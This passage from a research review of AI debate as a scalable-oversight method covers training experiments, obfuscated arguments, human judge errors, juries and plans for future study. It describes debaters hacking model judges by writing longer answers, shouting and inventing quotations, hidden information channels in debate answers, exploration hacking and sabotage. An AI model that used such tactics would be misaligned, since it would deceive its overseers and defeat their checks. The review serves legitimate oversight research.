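Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61. If it later accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.15, although it is still right 71% of the time. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

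The reported 99.87% probability that debate's peak was better is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also rests on only three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the 45% depends on a single run with the answer checker. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

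### Why Bob's critiques had to be short

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer distinguishes better solutions from worse ones.

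Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she must prepare for any objection he might raise. Even with the limit, he used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic error. One version of his instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because attacking earned him more reward. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

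Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't need Bob to be honest, because after training the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Bob can therefore attack her solution whether or not it is right. But they found many of his attacks disappointingly shallow. They also worry that a limit strict enough to prevent hacking may stop him from explaining a subtle mistake, so a wrong solution would be accepted.

To test whether Bob could do better, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. As with the 2024 logic puzzles, part of the difficulty was getting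 the judge to use the information a debater had.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster when she argued alone. In debates, Bob invented quotations from her solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him.

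When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge stayed more accurate during training, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge. Her replies were not especially honest or careful, as she used capital letters and accused Bob in turn, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. With the normal judge, a rebuttal added nothing, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when a critic can easily mislead the judge.

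In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but after training it reached about the same peak as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. As they note, this is a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than deception that a model has learned in training.

They also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the simple baseline. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy then fell quickly.

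### Why the two training experiments reached different verdicts

Wells and colleagues found that debate made the judge worse, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate protected it. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The model could already solve most of them | Room to improve at solving and criticising |
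| Debaters' reasoning | Capped at 768 tokens | No such cap |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B in the main run | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Critiques | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge during debate training | Rejects more correct solutions | Stays accurate for longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the first two rows. If a model can already solve the problems and criticise solutions, it has little to learn from debate. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to cap the model's reasoning, which made the problems artificially harder. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to solve familiar problems with less reasoning.

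The word limit probably explains more of the judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues removed it, their critic also came to dominate the game, despite harder problems and stronger models. Both groups therefore found that an unrestricted critic tends to exploit the judge. The DeepMind result shows that a word limit can prevent the worst of this on one kind of task, but nobody has yet tested the limit on the models and problems that Wells and colleagues used.

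The quality of the judge may matter too. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, questions whether this gap in strength is what matters. He trained very small models on school arithmetic problems, without debate, using eight judges. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of 12 combinations. One accepted solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

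The judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end. In two planned comparisons, the judge in the combination with the wider gap was fooled more quickly, even though it was stronger than the model it judged. Wang concedes that 12 combinations can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, so the study provides little evidence about the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. It still gives researchers a reason to compare several judges before attributing a debate's success or failure to its rules.

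### No recursion and no test of obfuscation

None of these games is recursive, because the judge always decides the original question. Anthropic avoided a tree of claims to make debates less fragile, and accepted that some questions might take a great deal of resources to settle or become impossible to settle. Arcadia Alignment's list of future work includes protocols that reward splitting a problem. Guan and Hou trained models on a recursive protocol, but the models learned too little for the experiment to test it.

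None of the experiments tests obfuscated arguments either. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish their game from the protocols designed to handle such arguments. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice may sometimes have written a wrong solution whose mistake neither she nor Bob could find, but the researchers did not plant such solutions or count them. One version of Bob's instructions does cover this case. If he can't find a mistake, he must not call the solution correct and should point the judge to the part that most needs checking.

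A direct test would measure how often Bob recognises that a solution is wrong but cannot say where, and how the judge responds. Competition problems are poorly suited to this test because their solutions are short enough for Bob to check line by line. If Alice's argument had a thousand steps and Bob doubted it but couldn't name the faulty step, a 150-word critique would leave him little room to explain why.

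## What happens when the judge is wrong

In the experiments with model judges, debaters often won by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. The theorems don't rule this out, because their standard is human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate, for instance, guarantees only the result the agreed procedure would give if people answered every question in it. If people wrongly trust a certain kind of study, an honest Alice has to predict that they will trust it, and the conclusion will rest on their mistake.

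*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. It might also try bribes or threats, even ones it couldn't carry out, as long as the judge believed them.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of getting a leaf claim wrong, independently each time the claim is judged. If Bob brings the debate to a false leaf, Alice still wins 10% of the time. But if the judge rules on that leaf five times and the majority decides, Alice wins only 0.9% of the time, and with eleven rulings she wins about 0.03% of the time.

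A second judge is right about 99% of all claims, and so errs a tenth as often as the first. The other 1% are false claims that two pieces of evidence are independent, which this judge always accepts. Alice can therefore split a false claim so that everything in her argument is true except one statement about independence. Bob correctly points to that statement, but the judge believes it, and Alice wins every time. Asking the judge again doesn't help, and neither does asking ten more people who make the same mistake. If the judge also rejects some recognisable kind of true claim, a dishonest Bob can steer the debate towards claims of that kind, and an honest Alice needs an argument that avoids them.

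Some systematic errors are easy to deal with once researchers know about them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even a fairly accurate judge model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If the order is random, neither debater can plan to benefit from this bias. An error is harder to deal with when a debater discovers it in training and the developer doesn't know about it.

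### The full computation and the shortcut

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Steiner asked what happens if people always find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. Bob could try to protect himself by giving the probability he expects the judge to give. Steiner thought this would fail because people's opinions can be inconsistent. Suppose people think "treatment A is the best" and "treatment B is the best" are each 80% likely. Alice can attack Bob for contradicting himself if he gives both claims 0.8, or for disagreeing with the judge if he gives either claim a lower probability.

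Irving replied that debate is a way of speeding up a large computation. In principle, a developer could do without debate by following every branch of an argument and asking a person about every leaf. Whether debate is safe then depends on two questions:

1. Is the result of this full computation safe, even with small changes to it?
2. Does training by debate produce a system that gives one of those results?

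Obfuscated arguments, and all the protocols designed against them, concern the second question. A systematic human bias can make the answer to the first question "no", in which case even a perfect protocol would still reach the wrong result, just faster.

The earlier example of 99 papers shows the difference between random and systematic errors. The claim holds if most of the papers are sound, but only 33 are. People who misjudge 10% of papers at random would accept about 36 of them, so the full count would still go against the claim. Suppose instead that people judge every paper correctly, except that they always accept unsound ones with very large samples. If 20 of the unsound papers have samples that large, people accept 53 papers and the full count gives the wrong answer.

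If people mistake only 10 flawed papers for sound ones, they accept 43 and the full count is right. In a debate, Alice might say that 66 papers are sound, including those 10. She is wrong about 33 papers, and the judge would recognise 23 of these errors. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob picks one of her 66 papers at random, so he exposes her in 35% of debates, compared with 50% if the judge recognised every error. The bias means that catching Alice takes more checks, but checking still works if the list of papers is fixed. If Alice can choose which papers count, she can add more that people misjudge until the full count is wrong too.

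Irving was especially worried about using scalable oversight to supervise AI systems that do safety research. Many organisations plan to do this, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training such systems for reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. It also predicts that AI systems will make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers' experience with colleagues may be a poor guide.

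### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

Irving told Steiner that a protocol might take over some of the burden by tolerating certain kinds of systematic error. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, had proposed one way to do this. He assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob then gets a new power with two rules:

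- Bob chooses a test that marks some questions as unreliable. When the debate reaches one of these, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
- The test may mark at most a fraction ε of questions.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument still holds with any fraction ε of the answers wrong. With ε at 10%, Bob can overrule nine of the answers about the 99 papers. If people accept 66 papers, Alice still has 57 and wins. If they accept 55, she has only 46 and loses, even if all 55 are sound. An honest debater therefore needs a margin large enough to cover the judge's possible errors, much as the protocols for obfuscated arguments require a stable argument.

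The test may be too large for Bob to write down. Irving adapted cross-examination by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff says whether to reject each human answer, and the players reset him after every question. They also try him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a lot in advance. Irving didn't see how to build him up gradually during the debate, because the same human question can come up in different branches of an argument. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

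Choosing which questions to measure ε on is a deeper problem. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could lead them to questions that are nearly all in that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no protection. Developers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they can't assume that people answer those correctly.

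Wei Dai, a reader of the post, raised the opposite problem. If the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them and stay within his limit. The same would happen to the 99 papers if ε were measured over all the questions that people ever answer. An ε measured over everyday questions can therefore both miss the errors that a dishonest Alice exploits and give the honest side too little protection against a hostile Bob.

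Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving suggested that researchers could compare ordinary answers with those of larger and more expert teams that take more time. Or developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The second method sets ε by what keeps the system useful, so it may give less protection than the judge's errors require.

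### When a jury helps

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also warn that a larger jury doesn't help if its members share a bias.

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem explains both points. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same chance of being right about the claim.

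| Chance that each juror is right | Jury of 3 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

If 40% of people hold a misconception, a large jury voting by majority will almost always reach the right verdict, but if 60% do, it will almost always reach the wrong one. Alice has some control over which claims the jury sees in a debate, so whether she can steer the debate to a claim that most jurors get wrong matters more than the jury's average accuracy. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial. Experiments in which debaters defend assigned statements don't test this case.

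Diversity among judges helps when it gives them different weaknesses. Suppose each of three judges always misjudges a different kind of claim. The other two will outvote whichever judge is wrong, so the majority is always right. But if two judges share a weakness, Alice can steer the debate to that kind of claim and win every time.

Errors that tend to coincide reduce the value of extra jurors even without a debater to exploit them. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) for the variation in a panel's errors implies that K judges are worth this many independent ones:

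```
K / (1 + (K − 1) × average correlation of their errors)
```

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 between them are equivalent to only two independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about this much overlap in a panel of language models, which was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, taking the majority of five votes from a small model instead of a single vote raised its accuracy on one test only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

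People may make more varied mistakes than models, which share much of their training data, but people can influence one another if they talk. Carro and colleagues tested this kind of influence in panels of models. In panels of seven identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer about twice as often as those in a mistaken minority. In mixed panels, judges in a mistaken minority gave up their answer more often. A jury that votes without discussion avoids this pressure but still needs members with different weaknesses.

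### A correct verdict with a hidden purpose

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still pick up a belief that the debate never tested. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can establish that it is while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge only has to decide whether the bridge is unsafe, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the hint is true.

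A simple search problem shows how correct answers can carry extra information. Alice has to find one faulty record in a database with two equal halves, one containing three faulty records and the other containing one. If she checks records at random and reports the first faulty one, her answer is always correct, but 75% of the time it comes from the half with more faulty records. Her answer therefore gives readers some information about which half has more. If Alice chooses where to look based on a secret, her answers can reveal that secret too.

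Holland and colleagues prove their main results for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers vary and Alice states a probability at each step. Bob can't prove a very small error, so Alice can add a small amount Δ to every honest estimate if a hidden statement is true, and subtract Δ if it is false. The yes-or-no answers drawn from her estimates then include slightly more yeses when the statement is true than when it is false.

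The permitted slack depends on the procedure's Lipschitz constant K, which measures how sensitive it is to small errors. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself says yes. Meanwhile, the information she reveals is at least proportional to

```
h × min(1, Δ²T)
```

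where h is the initial uncertainty about the hidden statement, in bits, and T is the number of steps. Each shift is tiny, but the information builds up over a long debate.

For K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps, and after 1,000 steps it is below 0.0002. More sensitive procedures require an even smaller Δ. The theorem therefore shows that a correct verdict doesn't close this channel, but it guarantees only a very small amount of leakage in debates of ordinary length. It also assumes that no step has a nearly certain outcome. It concerns what an observer could in principle infer from the transcript, so it doesn't establish that a human judge would notice or believe the hidden message.

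This strategy is arguably dishonest, since Alice knowingly shifts every figure. Holland and colleagues propose a stricter check that can catch her by letting Bob challenge her average error over the last W steps. This exposes a steady shift of 1/(d√W) or more. If Alice shifts her figures by this much, she wins at most one debate in 150. If she doesn't shift them, she still wins at least three in five when her claim is true. The check only reaches shifts that the old rules tolerated if W exceeds 256, and the judge has to examine all W steps. Alice could also keep her average error near zero by raising her figures on odd steps and lowering them on even ones. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

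The theorem doesn't directly apply to other protocols. When human answers are fixed, Alice must give the exact result of each step, so she has no such slack. In a recursive debate, she chooses the subclaims, which probably gives her far more room to select and frame than a shift of 0.04 percentage points does. Nobody has proved how much she could convey that way.

### What researchers have to measure in people

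Theory can establish how many errors a protocol tolerates, but not how many errors people make on the claims that trained debaters put to them, so researchers would have to measure Irving's ε on those claims. To be 95% confident that judges get fewer than 1% of them wrong, researchers would need to see judges evaluate about 300 randomly chosen claims without an error. They would also have to know the right answers. Comparing judges with a larger expert team would reveal only the errors that the experts don't share, so it would give a minimum error rate. Further training could lead the debaters to make new kinds of claims, and the old measurement would no longer apply.

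Existing results may make human judges look too reliable. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols work. It found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

For juries, researchers need to know how many people are wrong about the same claim, which they can't learn from an average accuracy figure. They can't learn it from model judges either, because the overlap between models' errors is little evidence of the overlap between people's. A proof also can't determine whether selective but truthful arguments change what people believe, but an experiment could test this. Researchers could give two groups of judges different winning arguments that the bridge is unsafe, one of which emphasizes evidence of poor maintenance, and then ask both groups who was to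 blame.

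## New protocols or more human experiments

Irving wrote in the 2025 comments on his post with Brown-Cohen that experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. A month before the post appeared, UK AISI, where he was chief scientist, stated in an alignment research agenda that the open problems could occupy ten times as many theorists. Almost everyone who works on debate wants both theory and experiments, but they disagree about what holds the method back now, and so about what to do next.

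### When better judges can't help

A flawed protocol fails however good its judges are. In the obfuscated logic example, nearly every debate ends at a true leaf, so even a judge who never makes a mistake will almost always rule for the liar. Training the judges, giving them more time or adding more of them makes no difference. Fixing the problem requires different rules or a more stable argument.

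Li and colleagues make the most specific claim about what the theory needs, concluding that the black-box assumption "must be relaxed in order to make further progress on debate protocols". Under this assumption, a protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. They proved the minimum amount of checking that an unstable argument then requires, and their own protocol already comes close to it. If they are right, new protocols that keep the assumption would gain little.

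However, theorists can't follow this advice by themselves. Relaxing the assumption requires finding a property of human judgement that a protocol can use, perhaps a regular pattern in how people answer related questions. Theorists can work out what such a property would make possible, but only studies of people can show whether human judgement has it.

Irving has a different reason for doing theory, which is that nobody can yet experiment on AI systems far more capable than people. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that today's models can sustain adversarial reasoning for only a couple of turns. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. Experiments on current models may therefore miss failures that appear only when both sides can argue at length, but a mathematical model can already include such debaters. Irving said that AI companies do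 hardly any theory because decades of success have taught them to rely on experiments.

UK AISI has tried to attract more theorists through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. One of its calls, *Computational Complexity Theory*, covers both formal guarantees and impossibility results, which are proofs that a certain kind of protocol can't work. Irving values the impossibility results as much as the guarantees. He pointed out that some of the most celebrated results in complexity theory are obstacles, from which researchers learn what any future proof has to get around. Researchers can already use the limit proved by Li and colleagues in this way for debate.

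### What only people can show

Irving also made the early case for studying people in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written with Amanda Askell. They argued that debate's success depends on how people reason, what biases they have and whether they can learn to judge better. Only experiments can answer these questions, and machine learning researchers are rarely trained to run them, so Irving and Askell called for social scientists to join the work. They also proposed having people play the debaters, because the language models of the time could not argue well enough.

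The physics debates at OpenAI used people in this way and are the best evidence for the approach. Irving and others had foreseen the danger in theory, but the debates were needed to show that a dishonest debater could exploit it in ordinary English. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "this was found first in empirics" and that there was still no good solution.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she was excited about experiments to make debate work in practice and "a bit less excited about pure theory work", though she thought work mixing the two could be helpful. Her preference makes sense given her hope that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare. Her 2020 recipe might not work for every false claim, and she found it plausible that fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know would break it. Honest debaters might also usually be able to find a compact and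 stable argument. Researchers can investigate both possibilities by watching skilled people debate.

She also hopes for a protocol that identifies when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Experiments could supply examples of such cases, but someone would still have to invent the protocol and show that a dishonest debater can't exploit it.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wanted to know when to trust what a model has learned from data without checking it in a debate. They wrote that machine learning experiments or theory would probably suit this question better than human experiments. Barnes's support for human experiments in 2025 doesn't contradict this. Experiments with people can show whether a judge follows an argument, but people are a poor substitute for a neural network when the question is what the network has learned.

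### The price of training

Based on his work with current models, Pfau expects them to keep generalizing fairly well from checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. A developer would then have a usable model without debate. In the same comments, Pfau argued that debate's usefulness would then depend on what it costs to add debate to training so that the model answers those looser questions more reliably.

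Irving is less confident that training carries over to new tasks. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a model that his team at DeepMind trained around 2022 to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write horrible poems about racism. Sparrow was far weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. But if they still fail in this way on unfamiliar tasks, debate would be needed for more than Pfau's argument assumes.

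Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest empirical question about their protocol is how to design a training set-up that works. They suspect the protocol as written is too restrictive for training, and suggest that experimenters keep only its main features, such as the reward for predicting Bob's errors and a training order in which Bob adapts to Alice. Guan and Hou tried to implement the whole protocol, so their failure is little evidence about whether a looser version would work.

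The Google DeepMind team thinks studies without training may not show what debate does best. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the main benefit was that the judge stayed accurate for longer, and this appeared only over the course of training. They call their results "a positive update" on whether debate training is feasible. They also say the game needs careful balancing, and they want a less restrictive way than word limits to stop the critic from exploiting the judge. So they are also looking for new protocol rules, but by trial and error.

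Most of these researchers therefore want more than one kind of work. Pfau also called it a priority to study whether debaters usually have stable arguments available, and Irving agreed with Barnes's comment about experiments. Irving, Pfau and others have since founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to combine theory with experiments. In its June 2026 launch post, Resolution uses debate as an example of why both are necessary, since a debate protocol is useless if its equilibria are safe but no practical training method can reach them.

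### Sorting the claims by the evidence they need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's debate sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer has to defend four claims. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What a proof could establish | What only data can establish |
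|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | When training leads to the best strategies | Whether models hold back in training |
| The game rewards correct answers if both sides play well | That honesty wins, under stated assumptions | Whether real arguments are stable and how often people misjudge leaf claims |
| The system behaves similarly after release | How far continued training can limit new errors | Whether errors stay rare in real use |
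| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | How many errors a given set-up can tolerate | How much damage one error would do |

Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that dividing a broad claim like this lets different people work on the parts at the same time and test each with proofs or experiments. UK AISI's agenda adds that researchers otherwise drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, even if others matter more.

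Theorists and experimenters disagree mostly about the claim that the debate game rewards correct answers. Every protocol since 2023 is an attempt to prove this claim under some set of assumptions. UK AISI's list of empirical problems covers those assumptions. Researchers should find out whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, whether small changes in the debaters' outputs overturn the result, and how to organise the human decisions at the end of a debate.

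Some of its theoretical problems come from the gap between the proofs and ordinary arguments. For example, Alice may restate a vague question before presenting ten independent pieces of evidence. If she restates it wrongly, all ten are worthless, so the argument depends on the restatement however much evidence she collects. UK AISI expects an accidental mistake there to do less harm than an error a debater chose for its effect. If theorists could make this precise, honest debaters might need less stability than the current proofs require.

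The claim about training raises the problem of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce. Training may then settle on a strategy that seems best only because the model never tried a better one. UK AISI suggests testing debaters by keeping one fixed and continuing to train the other against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing as well as it could.

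The final claim shows why a low error rate may not be enough. UK AISI uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a system will make very few mistakes given enough training and good enough human data. Learning theory usually treats those mistakes as random, but a capable system might choose when to make them. A system that gives 10,000 answers and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes about ten mistakes. They may do little harm if they are scattered at random among routine tasks, but if one is a false assurance that the next model is safe to release, it could do more harm than all the others combined.

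The agenda concludes that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety on their own, while full mathematical verification is probably out of reach. UK AISI doesn't believe anyone can yet make a strong case for safety from its debate sketch. It proposes combining debate with other evidence, such as honeypots (tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave) and studies of what happens inside the model. Independent arguments could then support one another even if each has flaws.

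### A better score or a reliable verdict

Barnes also wants human experiments to use well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wants researchers to test whether judges reach the right answer "with very high reliability" instead of whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small improvement takes many judgements, which researchers can afford only if each debate is cheap and shallow.

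Human experiments on debate need large samples to detect modest improvements reliably. If judges are right 60% of the time without debate and 70% with it, researchers need about 356 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with the usual 5% significance test. With 100 in each group, they would detect it only about a third of the time. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the consultancy group had 80 people.

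High reliability takes far fewer judgements to demonstrate. A perfect score on 59 debates gives 95% confidence that the judges' error rate is below 5%, because judges with an error rate of 5% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right.

| What researchers want to show | Judgements they need |
|---|---|
| Debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% | About 356 with debate and 356 without |
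| Debate raises accuracy from 50% to 95% | About 15 to 20 with debate and as many without |
| Judges are wrong less than 10% of the time | 29, all correct |
| Judges are wrong less than 5% of the time | 59, all correct |
| Judges are wrong less than 1% of the time | 299, all correct |

At one point in the OpenAI project, judges spent about an hour on each debate. At that pace, the 712 judgements needed to detect a ten-point gain would take 712 hours. A study that needed only 59 judgements could use the same hours for debates about twelve times as long, which would leave much more room for complicated arguments. Just 29 correct judgements in a row would have been enough to establish that judges were right more than 90% of the time, which was the project's own target.

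Irving told Barnes that he too had been stressing this higher standard, which he thought set her experiments apart from some later ones. The standard also fits the purpose of debate better, because someone supervising an AI system gains little from knowing that debate improved accuracy by ten points if the verdict is still wrong three times in ten.

But a test that allows no errors would often fail good judges. Judges who are right 99% of the time have about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 debates. If researchers allow one mistake, they need 93 judgements for the same level of confidence, and these judges would pass about three times in four.

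High accuracy can also mislead, because the questions might be so easy that judges would have answered them correctly without a debate. Comparing them with a group that judges without debate would show this, and the group can be small if the difference in accuracy is large. For example, if judges are right half the time alone and 95% of the time with debate, 15 to 20 judgements in each group are enough to detect the difference.

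A harder problem is that judges could get a perfect score on false arguments by rejecting everything that looks complicated. They would also reject many honest arguments, which is the failure Barnes cares about most. Researchers must therefore measure the two kinds of error separately. To be confident that judges accept fewer than 5% of false arguments and reject fewer than 5% of sound ones, they need judges to assess 59 arguments of each type, or 118 in all, without a mistake. The false and sound arguments should be about equally long, or judges could tell them apart by length.

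These numbers hold only if the judgements are independent. If ten people judge the same debate, they may all make the same mistake because one debater argued badly. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the number of judgements needed in each group rises from 356 to about 1,000. For the reliability test, 59 debates on different questions provide much more evidence than six debates with ten judges each.

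More participants would not have solved everything Irving complained about. In the main studies since 2020, the debates were too short for obfuscated arguments or concerned facts the honest debater could look up. Even in longer debates, obfuscated arguments might be too rare to show up by chance. If they occur in 2% of debates, a study of 59 debates has a 30% chance of including no obfuscated arguments. To study them reliably, researchers would have to give debaters a reason to obfuscate and choose questions that make obfuscation possible.

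Barnes and Christiano made two practical suggestions for such studies. The first is to appoint a "question-definer", because their debaters sometimes disagreed about what a physics puzzle meant. This person explains the wording without seeing the debate or knowing more physics than the judges. The second is to have debaters work in teams. When a debater is cross-examined about an earlier statement, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement answers for her, which gives her a reason to leave the teammate clear notes on what she meant. Both suggestions are easy to adopt, but none of the main studies of human judges since 2022 used either.

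UK AISI's agenda describes two other designs that could help. In sandwiching, a non-expert works with a model and tries to match the performance of a human expert. The expert can then point out mistakes the non-expert missed, but UK AISI warns that tasks people can supervise may be unusually easy for oversight methods, which would hide the methods' failures. In the other design, one team trains a model to have bad goals. Without knowing what the first team did, a second team then trains that model with a method such as debate, and the researchers measure how much bad behaviour remains.

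### Questions that could reveal hidden flaws

The 2025 agenda calls for a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, another Alignment Project call, invites tests for tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate. A further UK AISI call covers experiments on oversight protocols, including debate.

The most concrete proposal so far is Pfau's "proof advice" questions, in which the judge has to decide whether a textbook's proof, which only the debaters can see, uses a certain theorem. For instance, a book might prove a result about prime numbers by elementary counting, although another proof uses calculus. The dishonest debater can present the calculus proof, which is also correct, and say that any sensible author would use it. Since that proof has no error to find, the honest debater has to explain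 why the elementary proof is the more natural choice for this book.

Researchers can check the answer by opening the book, so they don't need a panel of experts to decide who was right. Pfau wanted to learn how often an honest debater can find a stable argument for a judgement such as calling a proof natural. Independent evidence may be scarce, since most reasons for that judgement come from the same mathematical training.

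The questions don't test obfuscation, though, because both debaters have the textbook and know the answer, and the dishonest debater's proof contains no hidden mistake. The design also resembles the experiments with hidden stories, in which the judge could follow the text but doesn't have it. But the researchers could forbid quotations from the book, which would force the honest debater to rely on argument.

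A dataset for obfuscation would need false claims that both debaters recognise as false, long arguments for them, and flaws that neither debater can find. It would also need sound arguments of similar length, and fresh experts to confirm that the flaws are hard to find. Building it is difficult because researchers must know what the debaters don't. The 2020 counting example offers one way to do this, since a computer can store the exact counts for every short range while the debaters have only estimates. The researchers could then see how often Bob misses a false range and whether the judge blames him for it. Such a game would be artificial, so a good result might not carry over to physics or law.

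### What money and AI researchers could speed up

Theory has attracted the largest recent sums. According to Resolution's launch post, the Alignment Project is a £30 million programme, though it also has a call for cognitive science. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In July 2026, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, with $52 million of it dependent on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety. This money covers many approaches to alignment, so debate will get only part of it.

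Irving expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments. A computer can check a proof, so a model that writes proofs gets a clear signal about whether it has succeeded, and models learn best from such signals. He also told 80,000 Hours that some of the missing theory may be shallow, meaning that researchers need the right definitions more than decades of deep mathematics. In that case, progress might take only six months or a year. Resolution takes a similar view of automation in its launch post, claiming that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue.

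The same post concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are still worse at this than the best researchers. Its proofs will describe simplified settings, so further experiments could always increase confidence in them. In debate research, an AI system might quickly prove what follows if human judgement has some convenient property, but learning whether people's judgements really have it would take much longer.

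Training experiments need money for computing and people to run them. Resolution says coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run many experiments on their own. Access to the strongest models is harder to buy, because AI companies may not share them with outside groups that lack good security. That access matters for debate because weak models may fail to learn the game at all, as Guan and Hou found. Resolution also describes a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams, which money alone won't fix, and admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

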